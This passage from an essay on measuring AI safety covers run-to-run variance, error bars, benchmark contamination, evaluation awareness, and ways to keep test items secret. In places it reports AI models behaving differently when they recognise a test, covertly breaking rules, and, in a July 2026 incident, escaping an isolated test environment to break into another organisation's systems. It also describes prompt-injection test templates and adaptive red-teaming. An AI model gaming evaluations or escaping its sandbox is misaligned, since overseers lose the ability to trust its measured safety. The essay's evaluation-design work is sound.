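For example, ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers give a value of 0.5. The share of prompts that drew answers from more than one class ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. The share was 9.5% among answers at temperature 0 and 19.6% among those at temperature 1.

This index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that always complied would score a perfect 1. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but refused least often (78.5% of the time), while Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and was among the least stable. Some of the instability also comes from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B's responses changed class on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for song lyrics or passages from books, where an inconsistent answer does less harm than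 it would for a request about weapons.

Larsen then drew smaller samples from the 20 answers to see how many an evaluator needs. A single answer matched the majority of the 20 for 92.4% of prompts, three answers for 95.0%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three. But this comparison treats the majority as the correct result. If a model refuses 14 times and complies six times, a sample of five that contains mostly refusals counts as accurate, although the model complies 30% of the time. Five answers are therefore usually enough to find a model's typical response, but finding its rare responses is much harder.

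Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts and many more answers. The method takes its name from electronics, where engineers test parts under heat or vibration to reveal faults sooner. Four models answered 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk. At temperature zero, each model answered every prompt three times for an ordinary benchmark score from 0 to 1, and 100 times for an estimate of how often it failed.

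GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly the same benchmark scores, 0.989 and 0.978. But across 9,000 answers each, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that tests with few answers can hide large differences in reliability.

The number of answers probably explains less of this contrast than it seems to. An average based on three answers per prompt is noisier than one based on 100, but it isn't systematically higher. The two measures also score some answers differently. The benchmark score gives half credit to an answer that neither clearly refuses nor contains harmful content, while the failure rate counts it as a complete failure. Such answers made up 14% of Gemma's total. With half credit for them, the 9,000 answers would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Chance can't easily explain the large gap that remains between these and the higher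 scores from three answers per prompt, so the two stages may have differed in another way, perhaps in the judging.

The size of Gemma's disadvantage depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful content counts, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Adding unclear refusals raises the ratio to 11. Adding gibberish, which made up 6% of GPT-OSS's answers, lowers it to 2.5. Gemma did worse under all three definitions, so at least the order of the two models is secure.

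Broadwater's estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. At the prices Broadwater paid, 50 answers to each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers, though larger models and agents would cost far more to test. GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8, so temperature zero was not always the safest setting. Broadwater also warns that answers from the same server may not be fully independent, in which case the usual formulas would understate the uncertainty of the estimates.

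Both studies tested mostly small models, and the most capable models may fail less often. That would make repeated testing more necessary, because rarer failures take more answers to find.

### Alternatives to the median

The table below compares six ways of summarising five runs for two invented models, each tested on 100 tasks. Model X has a 10% chance of failing each task. Model Y fails the same ten tasks in every run and passes the rest. The figures for X are averages over many sets of five runs.

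| Summary of five runs | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the run scores | 90 | 90 |
| Median of the run scores | about 90 | 90 |
| Worst run score | about 86.5 | 90 |
| Tasks that pass on the median of five | 99.1 | 90 |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 59.0 | 90 |
| Tasks passed in at least one run | almost 100 | 90 |

The mean and median of the run scores don't distinguish these models. X does better on the median for each task, while Y passes more of the tasks in all five runs. Y's failures are easier to find and fix, but an attacker who knows about one can use it every time. An attacker who kept trying would eventually make X fail any task, with a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts.

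The mean is the right summary for estimating how much harm a model will cause over many requests, because every failure counts towards it in proportion to how often it happens. An interval around the mean shows how precise the estimate is. The worst of several runs is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it tends to get worse as evaluators add runs, so it can be compared only between models tested with the same number of runs.

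The chance that every run passes matters most to people who can't check an answer or try again. A model that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all of five runs and a 35% chance of passing all of ten. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models on Deterministic Programming Tasks* (2026), summarised in *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, tested 16 models on 100 problems with five runs each. Average success was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems solved in all five runs. Some closely matched models changed order when the researchers ranked them by that share instead of by average success.

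Rabanser and colleagues use their five runs to score outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²,

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. They found only modest consistency even among the newest of their 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. A possible reason is that a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, consistency is useful only next to a success or safety rate.

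A safety index seems more informative if it reports the mean of five runs with an interval, and the share of items passed in all five, instead of a median. This requires no extra testing.

### More runs or more items

Five runs of a 200-item suite produce 1,000 answers, but these are less informative than answers to 1,000 different items. Part of the error in a score comes from the model's varying answers to the same item. The rest comes from the choice of items. For *n* unrelated items and *K* runs, the standard error of the mean score is

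√((*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*).

*V* is the variance of pass rates between items, and *W* is the average variance of results within an item. More runs reduce only the *W* term, while more items reduce both terms.

Suppose a model always passes 75% of the items, always fails 15% and passes the remaining 10% half the time. Its true score is 80, *V* is 0.135 and *W* is 0.025. The standard error is 2.8 points for one run of 200 items and 2.6 for the mean of five runs. It would be 1.3 for one run of 1,000 items, which costs about the same as five runs of 200.

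An evaluator who estimated uncertainty only from the spread of the five run scores would be far too confident. In this example, that calculation gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the mean. Because all five runs use the same 200 items, this figure is correct for the model's performance on those items but too small for how it handles requests of that kind in general, which is what most readers want to know. A report should therefore explain what its error bars cover and how wide they are. The bars in Rabanser and colleagues' charts, for example, extend one standard error each way, roughly half the width of a 95% interval.

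More runs are still worthwhile when new items are expensive to write or when the aim is to find rare failures. Estimating *W* requires at least two runs. But if the aim is to rank models, most of the budget should usually go to items.

### Error bars on the index

If the evaluators test each dimension with separate items, the standard error of the index is

√(*w*₁²*e*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²*e*ₙ²),

where *e*ᵢ is the standard error of dimension *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. For a single run of pass-or-fail items, the standard error of a score *s* on *m* items is √(*s*(100 − *s*)/*m*). With 200 items per dimension, Model A's score of 50 for answering harmless requests has a standard error of 3.5 points, and its score of 95 for prompt-injection resistance has one of 1.5.

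With all four dimensions weighted equally, Model A has an index of 81.75 (standard error 1.2 points), Model B has 81.0 (1.4) and Model C has 80.25 (1.3). A leads B by 0.75 points. If the models' failures are unrelated, the standard error of that gap is √(1.2² + 1.4²), or about 1.8 points, so the lead is far from statistically significant.

The evaluators would need about 4,600 items per dimension, or 18,400 in all, for a measured gap of 0.75 points to reach significance. That is more than the 12,000 hidden prompts in AILuminate. The requirement may be lower because all the models are tested on the same items. If A's and B's results on those items correlated at 0.3, about 3,300 per dimension would be enough. However, a true gap of 0.75 points would reach significance in only about half of tests with 4,600 items per dimension, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one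 as above it. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 9,400 items per dimension.

No number of runs could replace these items unless the models' answers varied so much that nearly all the error came from *W*. An index that reports a median of five runs to two decimal places can therefore look much more precise than it is.

### Items that share a source

All of these calculations assume that the items are unrelated. If the evaluators build *m* items from each task, and results on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* items are worth only about

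*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated ones. AgentS4D, the agent test by Zhou and colleagues, has about 4.3 cases per task. If the correlation were 0.5, its 328 cases would be worth about 123 unrelated ones. For an agent that behaved unsafely 68% of the time, the standard error would then be 4.2 points instead of 2.6.

Zhou and colleagues resample whole tasks so that they don't have to estimate the correlation. They draw 76 tasks at random from the original 76, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They include every run from each task drawn and recalculate the result. They repeat this 5,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on the mix of tasks.

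Zhou and colleagues point out that this method can't measure run-to-run variation when each case has run only once. This limitation affects their comparison of 66 cases that shared a task, an attack strategy and a type of harm but hid the attack in different places, such as a file or a web page. The unsafe rate for the same agent differed between hiding places by 40.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 32.9 to 49.3.

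Nearly all of these comparisons involve two cases, each with one run per agent, so the difference for a single agent is usually either 0 or 100 points. If outcomes were independent, two cases with the same 68% chance of an unsafe result would still end differently 44% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Agents are probably more consistent than that, and the hiding place may well matter a great deal, but only repeated runs could show how much of the 40.6 points is chance. With several runs per case, evaluators could draw tasks first and then runs within each task, so that the interval covered variation between tasks and between runs.

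### Reporting ranges of ranks

The same resampling can show how reliable a ranking is. In each repetition, the evaluators draw a new set of items or source tasks, use it for every model, recalculate the index and rank the models again. They then report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks. The table gives approximate results for the made-up models with 200 unrelated items per dimension, again assuming that the models fail independently of one another.

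| Model | Index | 95% interval | Share of resamples in first place | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.75 | 79.4 to 84.1 | 58% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 81.0 | 78.3 to 83.7 | 30% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 80.25 | 77.7 to 82.8 | 13% | 1 to 3 |

Any of the three models could plausibly be first or last, much like the top six in Contreras's test of 20 models. These ranges cover only the error from the choice of items and the variation in the answers. They assume fixed weights and a fixed judge, and changing either could reorder the models again.

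A ranking in which every model is "1 to 3" draws attention to the differences that the data support. B answers 82% of harmless requests and A only 50%, a gap of 32 points with a standard error of about 4.5. A buyer can rely on that difference, even with 200 items and one run. Such a ranking may still disappoint a buyer who wanted a winner, and index makers may worry that nobody will quote it.

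## How models come to have seen the tests, and how to detect it

Contamination is a model's prior exposure to test items, or near copies of them, that changes its score. Error bars don't account for it. A model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark will refuse them in every run, so repeating the test can't reveal the problem.

### Routes of exposure

Developers train language models on text from across the web, including published benchmarks. Restricting access to the original file offers limited protection because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A restricted benchmark can also reach a model indirectly, for example when a developer trains the model on the output of another model that has seen the test items.

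Models can also see the tests through safety training, which is a more deliberate route. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Public attack sets are a convenient source of these requests, and many safety tests use the same sets.

Developers also use models to write synthetic training data. If they supply benchmark items as examples, the model may produce near copies, and training on these can help a model almost as much as training on the originals. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

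Testing can itself expose the items, because the developer of a closed model receives every prompt that evaluators send. Scale AI notes in its paper on FORTRESS that developers monitor requests for signs of misuse, so harmful prompts are especially likely to attract attention. The experts who wrote the FORTRESS prompts tried out attacks on models from several developers, so those companies may have logged versions of the prompts, including some from Scale AI's private set. Whether a company may train on logged prompts depends on its terms of service. If evaluators use another company's model as the judge, that company receives the items too.

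An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Early checks flagged visits to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that such a visit doesn't show whether the agent found the answers or only a description of the benchmark. The test environment may also contain the answers, for example in a later version of the code that the agent has to repair.

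Cutting off internet access usually stops models from searching online, but it can fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping test items private in a held-out set prevents only direct exposure to them. A model may still have seen the documents the items are based on, or learned the outcome of an event it has to predict. It may also have been trained on so many similar items that it recognises the pattern. Pattern recognition is probably the main concern for refusals, because a model could learn to refuse a familiar style of jailbreak without getting better at judging harm. Outside coders checked 41 documents and found none that addressed all the kinds of contamination,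 though they often disagreed about individual entries.

### When training on the tests is a fault

If a model memorises the answer to a maths problem, its score no longer measures mathematical ability. Memorising refusals is different, because the right response to every harmful request is much the same and developers want the model to learn it. Training on public harmful prompts is a fault only if the model doesn't also improve on unseen ones.

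Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and their developers train both on the same public benchmark. Both then refuse 96% of its items. On new harmful requests, the first model refuses 95% and the second still refuses 80%, so only the first has become safer. If a third model made the same gain on the benchmark but refused 88% of new requests, half of its 16-point gain would have carried over to new requests.

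A score isn't necessarily misleading just because the developer trained on the benchmark, since the gain may carry over to new items. Most detection methods look for signs of exposure. Only comparing the model's scores on the benchmark and on new items measures how much of the gain carries over.

### Searching for copies of the items

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test item is to search its training data for short runs of words from the item, and flag the item if a long enough stretch matches. Developers of closed models rarely give access to their training data. Outsiders can search public web pages instead, but a match there shows only that the model could have seen the item.

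Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied a text-matching method to 513 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The method flagged 13.8% of the questions, and as many as 66.7% of those in philosophy. But the sample averages only about nine questions per subject, so the philosophy figure may represent just six questions.

Text matching misses reworded or translated items. Ulurmak and Kurban list a tool that uses a strong language model to look for rewordings, but it is expensive, depends on that model's judgement and still requires the training data.

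Benchmark makers can make the search easier by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code before training, but this depends on them choosing to filter for it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly seen a document that contained it. A model that can't complete the code may still have seen the test items, because people often copy items without the code, and a model may not remember it.

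### Testing the model's probabilities

Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's output can check whether it finds an item suspiciously predictable. They feed it the text of the item and calculate

*L* = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ)/*t*,

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gave to token *k* after reading the tokens before it, and *t* is the number of tokens. A value of *L* well above that of comparable unseen text suggests that the model has seen the item. The difficulty is finding comparable text, because ordinary phrasing is predictable anyway. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that such signals can be weak for modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording.

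Oren and colleagues published a test in 2023 that avoids this difficulty by using the order of the items. They calculate the probability a model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order, then in many random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all of 99 random orders. The test misses exposure if the developer shuffled the items before training or the model saw them on separate pages. A file sorted by topic could give a false alarm.

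CoDeC, a newer method, compares *L* for an item on its own with *L* after the model has read other items from the same benchmark. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that the extra items usually make unseen text more predictable because they show the model what to expect. If the model has memorised the item, the extra items tend to disrupt its recall and make the item less predictable. The contamination score is the share of items for which *L* falls.

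All three methods need token probabilities, which many closed models don't reveal in full. They may also miss contamination in models that have gone through later stages of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, can hide earlier contamination. It also found that training a finished reasoning model on test items with worked solutions left hardly any trace.

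In safety training, developers often train a model to predict only the refusal, not the request before it. The model can then learn to refuse a benchmark's prompts without assigning their text a higher probability. Detection methods that rely on that probability may therefore miss contamination from safety training, the kind that matters most for a safety index.

### Completing a partial item

Evaluators can test for memorisation without seeing the model's probabilities by giving it part of an item and asking for the rest. A long exact match is strong evidence of exposure. For multiple-choice questions, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a version that hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer but rarely helps it guess the exact wording of a wrong one.

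A model's failure to complete a test item is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the item, because it may have learned from the item without being able to recite it. Completion results are also harder to interpret for safety benchmarks. A model may refuse to write out the rest of a harmful request, and many such requests are so short and generic that it could guess the ending.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

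The best-documented case of models having seen a test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 but, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), advised developers to stop using it.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The checking software for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included this setting and correctly linked it to a specific later release of the software.

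The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description and original fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Gemini, for example, gave details of one fix, including line numbers, when GPT-5 supplied only the task's ID.

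For the audit, engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), such as checks for details that the task description never mentioned. Contamination and faulty tasks made each other worse, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass checks that an equally able model that had not seen it would fail.

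This is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised each score. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised or estimate what the model would have scored without memorisation. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. But in a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a less contaminated benchmark isn't necessarily better.

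### Comparing public items with new ones

Rewording the public items and testing the model again is a simple way to check whether a gain carries over. If the model refuses the original request but complies with a faithful paraphrase, it has probably learned the wording. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the types of change before scoring, and reporting the original and reworded scores with their uncertainty. However, a paraphrase can change how harmful a request sounds, and a model trained on many rewordings may pass anyway.

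Entirely new questions are a stronger test if they match the old ones in topic, style and difficulty. For GSM1k (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match the public set GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of overfitting (learning the public set too specifically).

For a safety example, suppose a model refuses 96% of 400 public requests and 88% of 400 matched new ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

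√(0.96 × 0.04/400 + 0.88 × 0.12/400) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, but the new requests might be harder to recognise as harmful. To check, the evaluators give the same items to a second model, which refuses 93% of the public requests and 92% of the new ones. If the new items are harder by the same amount for both models, difficulty accounts for about 1 point, and the other 7 points must have another cause, such as contamination.

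That estimate is less certain than the original gap because it depends on four measured rates. Its standard error is about 2.7 points if the errors are independent, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 12 points. Ideally, the second model's training ended before the public items came out. If it has seen them too, the comparison will understate the effect of exposure on the first model.

The first model leads by 3 points on the public items and trails by 4 on the new ones. If the test has a weight of 1/4, the 8-point gap between the first model's public and new scores would add 2 points to its index when the index uses the public items.

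### Evidence from safety tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 look for contamination in safety benchmarks. The nearest equivalent to GSM1k is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). It tested ten guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

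The two sets weren't matched. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that let nearly everything through would score much better on the public set. To correct for this, the last two columns below give the estimated share of harmful prompts that each guardrail caught. The estimates are ranges because Young doesn't report results for the ten new harmless prompts separately.

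| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts only | Harmful new prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The gap for Llama Guard 3 8B shrinks from 26 points to almost nothing, while Qwen3Guard's remains above 50. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that a difference between the new and public prompts could explain the results. The new prompts disguised their purpose as business or research, whereas many of the public ones were openly harmful. The study does show that a good score on well-known attacks can be a poor guide to performance on subtler ones.

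### Evaluation awareness

New items don't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can occur whether or not the model has seen the items. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it became much more common during an experimental OpenAI training run, in which the model went from mentioning it 2% of the time to 20.6%.

If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test, comparing public and new items won't reveal it, because both scores rise and the gap between them may not change. In the worked example, the model might refuse fewer than 88% of similar requests from real users.

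Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how a model's awareness of being tested relates to its refusals. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 harmful FORTRESS prompts that most often made it mention testing. The table leaves out answers that were too short to grade.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of graded answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
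| No test | 67% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 11% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 11% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4% | 77.2% |
| All answers | 100% | 44.7% |

If mentioning a test caused all of the extra refusals, test awareness would have raised the overall refusal rate by 10 points, from 34.7% to 44.7%. The real effect could be smaller, because the most obviously harmful prompts may also look most like tests. It would probably be smaller still on ordinary prompts, where test awareness is less common. Refusals were also much more common when the model's output mentioned a test of safety than when it mentioned a test of abilities.

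Causal studies disagree about how thoughts of being tested affect a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting such thoughts into a model's reasoning had little effect on its benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts raised refusals by Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS. Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts reduced covert rule-breaking, so part of the apparent benefit of training against covert rule-breaking may come from awareness of the test.

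Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about that conclusion in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified 5,000 of QwQ-32B's roughly 1.8 million neurons (small computing units) that behaved differently when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks and reduced refusals. But the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because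 the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. An experiment that suppresses awareness may therefore also weaken a model's safeguards and make it look less safe than it is in normal use.

Cues about the setting don't always make models more cautious. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that when prompts presented a request as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 points. On HarmBench, 21 of 140 effects of such framing were statistically significant, and compliance rose by up to 30 points. If the study used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant effects. An index maker can't correct for awareness by subtracting the same number of points from every model, because both the size and direction of the effect vary.

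Counting the remarks in a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out, a model could act on awareness that it never puts into words. Researchers can look for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, but outsiders rarely have the necessary access to closed models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites evidence that models score as safer after training on documents about how evaluators design tests, even if the models never mention being tested. A developer could therefore keep every test item out of the training data and still raise a model's safety score by including papers that describe the tests.

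## Keeping tests unseen and scores comparable

An index maker who keeps the same task suite for years can compare new models with old ones directly. But every test of a closed model sends the items to its developer, so the suite becomes less secret each time evaluators use it. Suppose a model scored 80 for refusing harmful requests in 2025 and its successor scores 90 on the same suite in 2026. The successor may be safer, or its developer may have trained it on the items. If the evaluators had switched to new items to rule that out, they could not have compared the two scores. Several methods reduce this conflict, but none removes it.

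### Held-out sets

The most common remedy is to keep some items private. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons randomly drew AILuminate's 12,000 hidden official prompts and 12,000 practice prompts from the same pool. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest.

The two sets were drawn at random, so they should be about equally hard. A model that does clearly better on the practice set has probably learned some of it. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of even half a point would be suspicious. MLCommons would have to run this check itself, because outsiders have neither the official prompts nor the official judge.

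Drawing the practice and official sets from a common pool also has a drawback, because MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of one original. If variants of the same prompt end up in both sets, training on the practice set also prepares a model for the official one, and no gap appears between its two scores.

FORTRESS has 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. Scale AI combines the public and private prompts into one risk score, where lower is better. Suppose a model scores 40 on both groups, and its developer then trains it on the public prompts until it scores 5 on those. If none of the improvement carries over to the private prompts, the combined score falls to about 23, and the model looks much safer than it is. Reporting the public and private scores separately would make the gap between 5 and 40 visible.

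Scale AI's FORTRESS paper gives scores for the public prompts alone. DeepSeek-R1 scores 78.1 on these and 74.4 in the combined ranking, while o1 scores 21.7 and 19.4. If the ranking weights every prompt equally and nothing else changed, their scores on the private prompts would be about 71 and 17. The private prompts may therefore be a little easier. If so, a model that had learned some of the public prompts could score similarly on both groups and arouse no suspicion.

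ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, allows for such differences when it checks open-source entries. It accepts a new score only if the results on public and hidden tasks differ by no more than a set limit. The limit is 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, 10 for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where they are harder. A 15-point limit could let a good deal of contamination go undetected, so evaluators get a much better check if they match the difficulty of the two sets from the start.

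### What developers see during a test

Developers of closed models receive the prompts used to test them, even private ones, so ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data. It still calls the tasks in these tests "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can access the more secret set it uses for its competition.

A no-retention agreement can keep test items out of logs that a developer might later use for training. Evaluators can enforce the agreement if they discover a breach, but that would be difficult because outsiders can't see what happens on the developer's servers. Deleting the prompts also doesn't undo anything the developer learned while they were there.

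These agreements also depend on the developer's consent. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a data-retention rule that overrode existing no-retention contracts for some new models. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. An index maker with the same policy would have had to leave a leading model out of its ranking.

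With open-weight models, evaluators can avoid the problem by running the models on their own computers. Agents need more care because they may pass test items to other companies through their tools. ARC Prize leaves web search off so that models don't leak its tasks in their queries. A safety index that tests agents on the web could use simulated websites for the same reason, although agents may then find it easier to tell that they are being tested.

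### Rotation

If evaluators can't keep test items secret for long, they can replace them before exposure does much damage. Li and colleagues update Libra-Leaderboard every quarter. In each round, they test models on a sample of their safety datasets and publish all the items from the previous round. Outsiders can then look for faulty items and check the old results, and developers gain little by training on items that are no longer in the test.

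Changing the selection of datasets does not make the items new. Li and colleagues created only ten of their 57 datasets and collected the rest from other sources, and a model may have trained on a public dataset long before it comes up in the rotation.

Writing new items is expensive. An index with 200 items for each of four dimensions would need 3,200 new ones a year to replace them all each quarter. Replacing 25% each quarter would take 800 a year, but an item would stay in use for up to a year. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can move into AILuminate's official set in this way while it watches for signs of overfitting. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year.

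Rotation also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. If the spring selection is easier than the winter one, models tested in spring will look safer. Evaluators can rerun every model in each round, but the cost rises with the number of models, and they can't rerun a closed model after its developer withdraws it.

### Generated items

Software can produce new items more cheaply by filling in a template just before each test. To test for prompt injection, a template might describe an email that hides an instruction to send a file to an outside address, and the software would choose the sender, file and address. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider this especially useful for commercial models, whose developers may log the prompts. Logged items are less useful to a developer if the next test uses different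 ones.

The evaluators record the random seed the software used to choose the test items, so that they can give every model the same ones. An auditor can later use the seed to recreate the test, but developers mustn't be able to guess it in advance.

*Model Evaluation for Responsible AI* (Naik, 2026) describes a personal project that tests six models every Friday. Software draws 500 prompts from a collection of 29,362, using a seed based on the date. Since the code and the collection are public, a developer could work out each Friday's prompts in advance. Many of the prompts have also been public for years, because the collection includes HarmBench and XSTest.

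The sample of attacks changes from week to week, which adds noise. Each model faces 400 attacks, so if 10% succeed, the difference between two weekly results has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A change of 4 points could easily be due to which attacks were sampled.

A safer procedure is to pick a random seed and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the test. The fingerprint is a code computed from the seed that can't feasibly be used to recover the seed. When the evaluators reveal the seed afterwards, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that they did not change the seed after seeing the results.

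Templates have two weaknesses. A model can learn the template itself and recognise the attack whatever names the software inserts. The new items may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Evaluators can check this by running the same reference models on each batch, but detecting small differences takes many items. If a reference model passes 80% of 200 old items and 80% of 200 new ones, the difference has a standard error of 4 points, so a shift of several points in difficulty could go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 3,200 items per batch. Using several reference models helps, but the gain is limited because models tend to fail the same items.

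### Attackers that adapt

Even a secret list of attacks tests only whether a model resists those attacks. Evaluators can instead have a person or another model carry out the attacks and adapt them to each answer, which makes memorising old attacks much less useful.

However, models no longer face identical items, so a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the attacker happened to find a good approach early. To limit this problem, evaluators can give the attacker the same goals, number of attempts and stopping rule for every model, and repeat the whole test to see how much the results vary. They also need to keep the attacker the same, because if it improves from one year to the next, newer models will look less safe than they are.

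Li and colleagues built a public version of this, called the Safety Arena. Users write a prompt, optionally apply any of 12 built-in modifications that make it more adversarial, and vote on which of two anonymous models gave the safer answer. Both models in a pair get the same prompt, but prompts differ between pairs. The first edition of Libra-Leaderboard did not use the votes because there were too few.

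Attacks written against one model may work unusually well on similar models, which puts the developer of those models at a disadvantage. For FORTRESS, Scale AI therefore had its prompt writers aim about a fifth of their trial attacks at models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest at models from other developers.

### Linking an old suite to a new one

When evaluators replace a test suite, they can convert scores between the old and new versions by running reference models on both. Suppose three models get the following scores.

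| Reference model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 |
| Q | 80 | 76 |
| R | 70 | 67 |

Every 10 points on the old suite correspond to 9 on the new one, so the slope is 0.9. Since 0.9 × 80 is 72 and Q scored 76, the constant is 4:

new = 0.9 × old + 4.

A new model is tested only on the new suite and scores 80. Its equivalent score on the old scale is (80 − 4)/0.9, or 84.4, which puts it between P and Q.

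Real scores would not fit a line exactly. If each score on the new suite had a standard error of 2 points, the newcomer's converted score would have a standard error of about 2.7, compared with 2.2 if the evaluators knew the line perfectly. Using more reference models would reduce the extra error that comes from estimating the line.

The line is also unreliable outside the range of the reference models. A new model that scores 95 on the new suite would get 101.1 on the old scale, which is impossible. New models are often better than all the old ones, so index makers will often face this problem.

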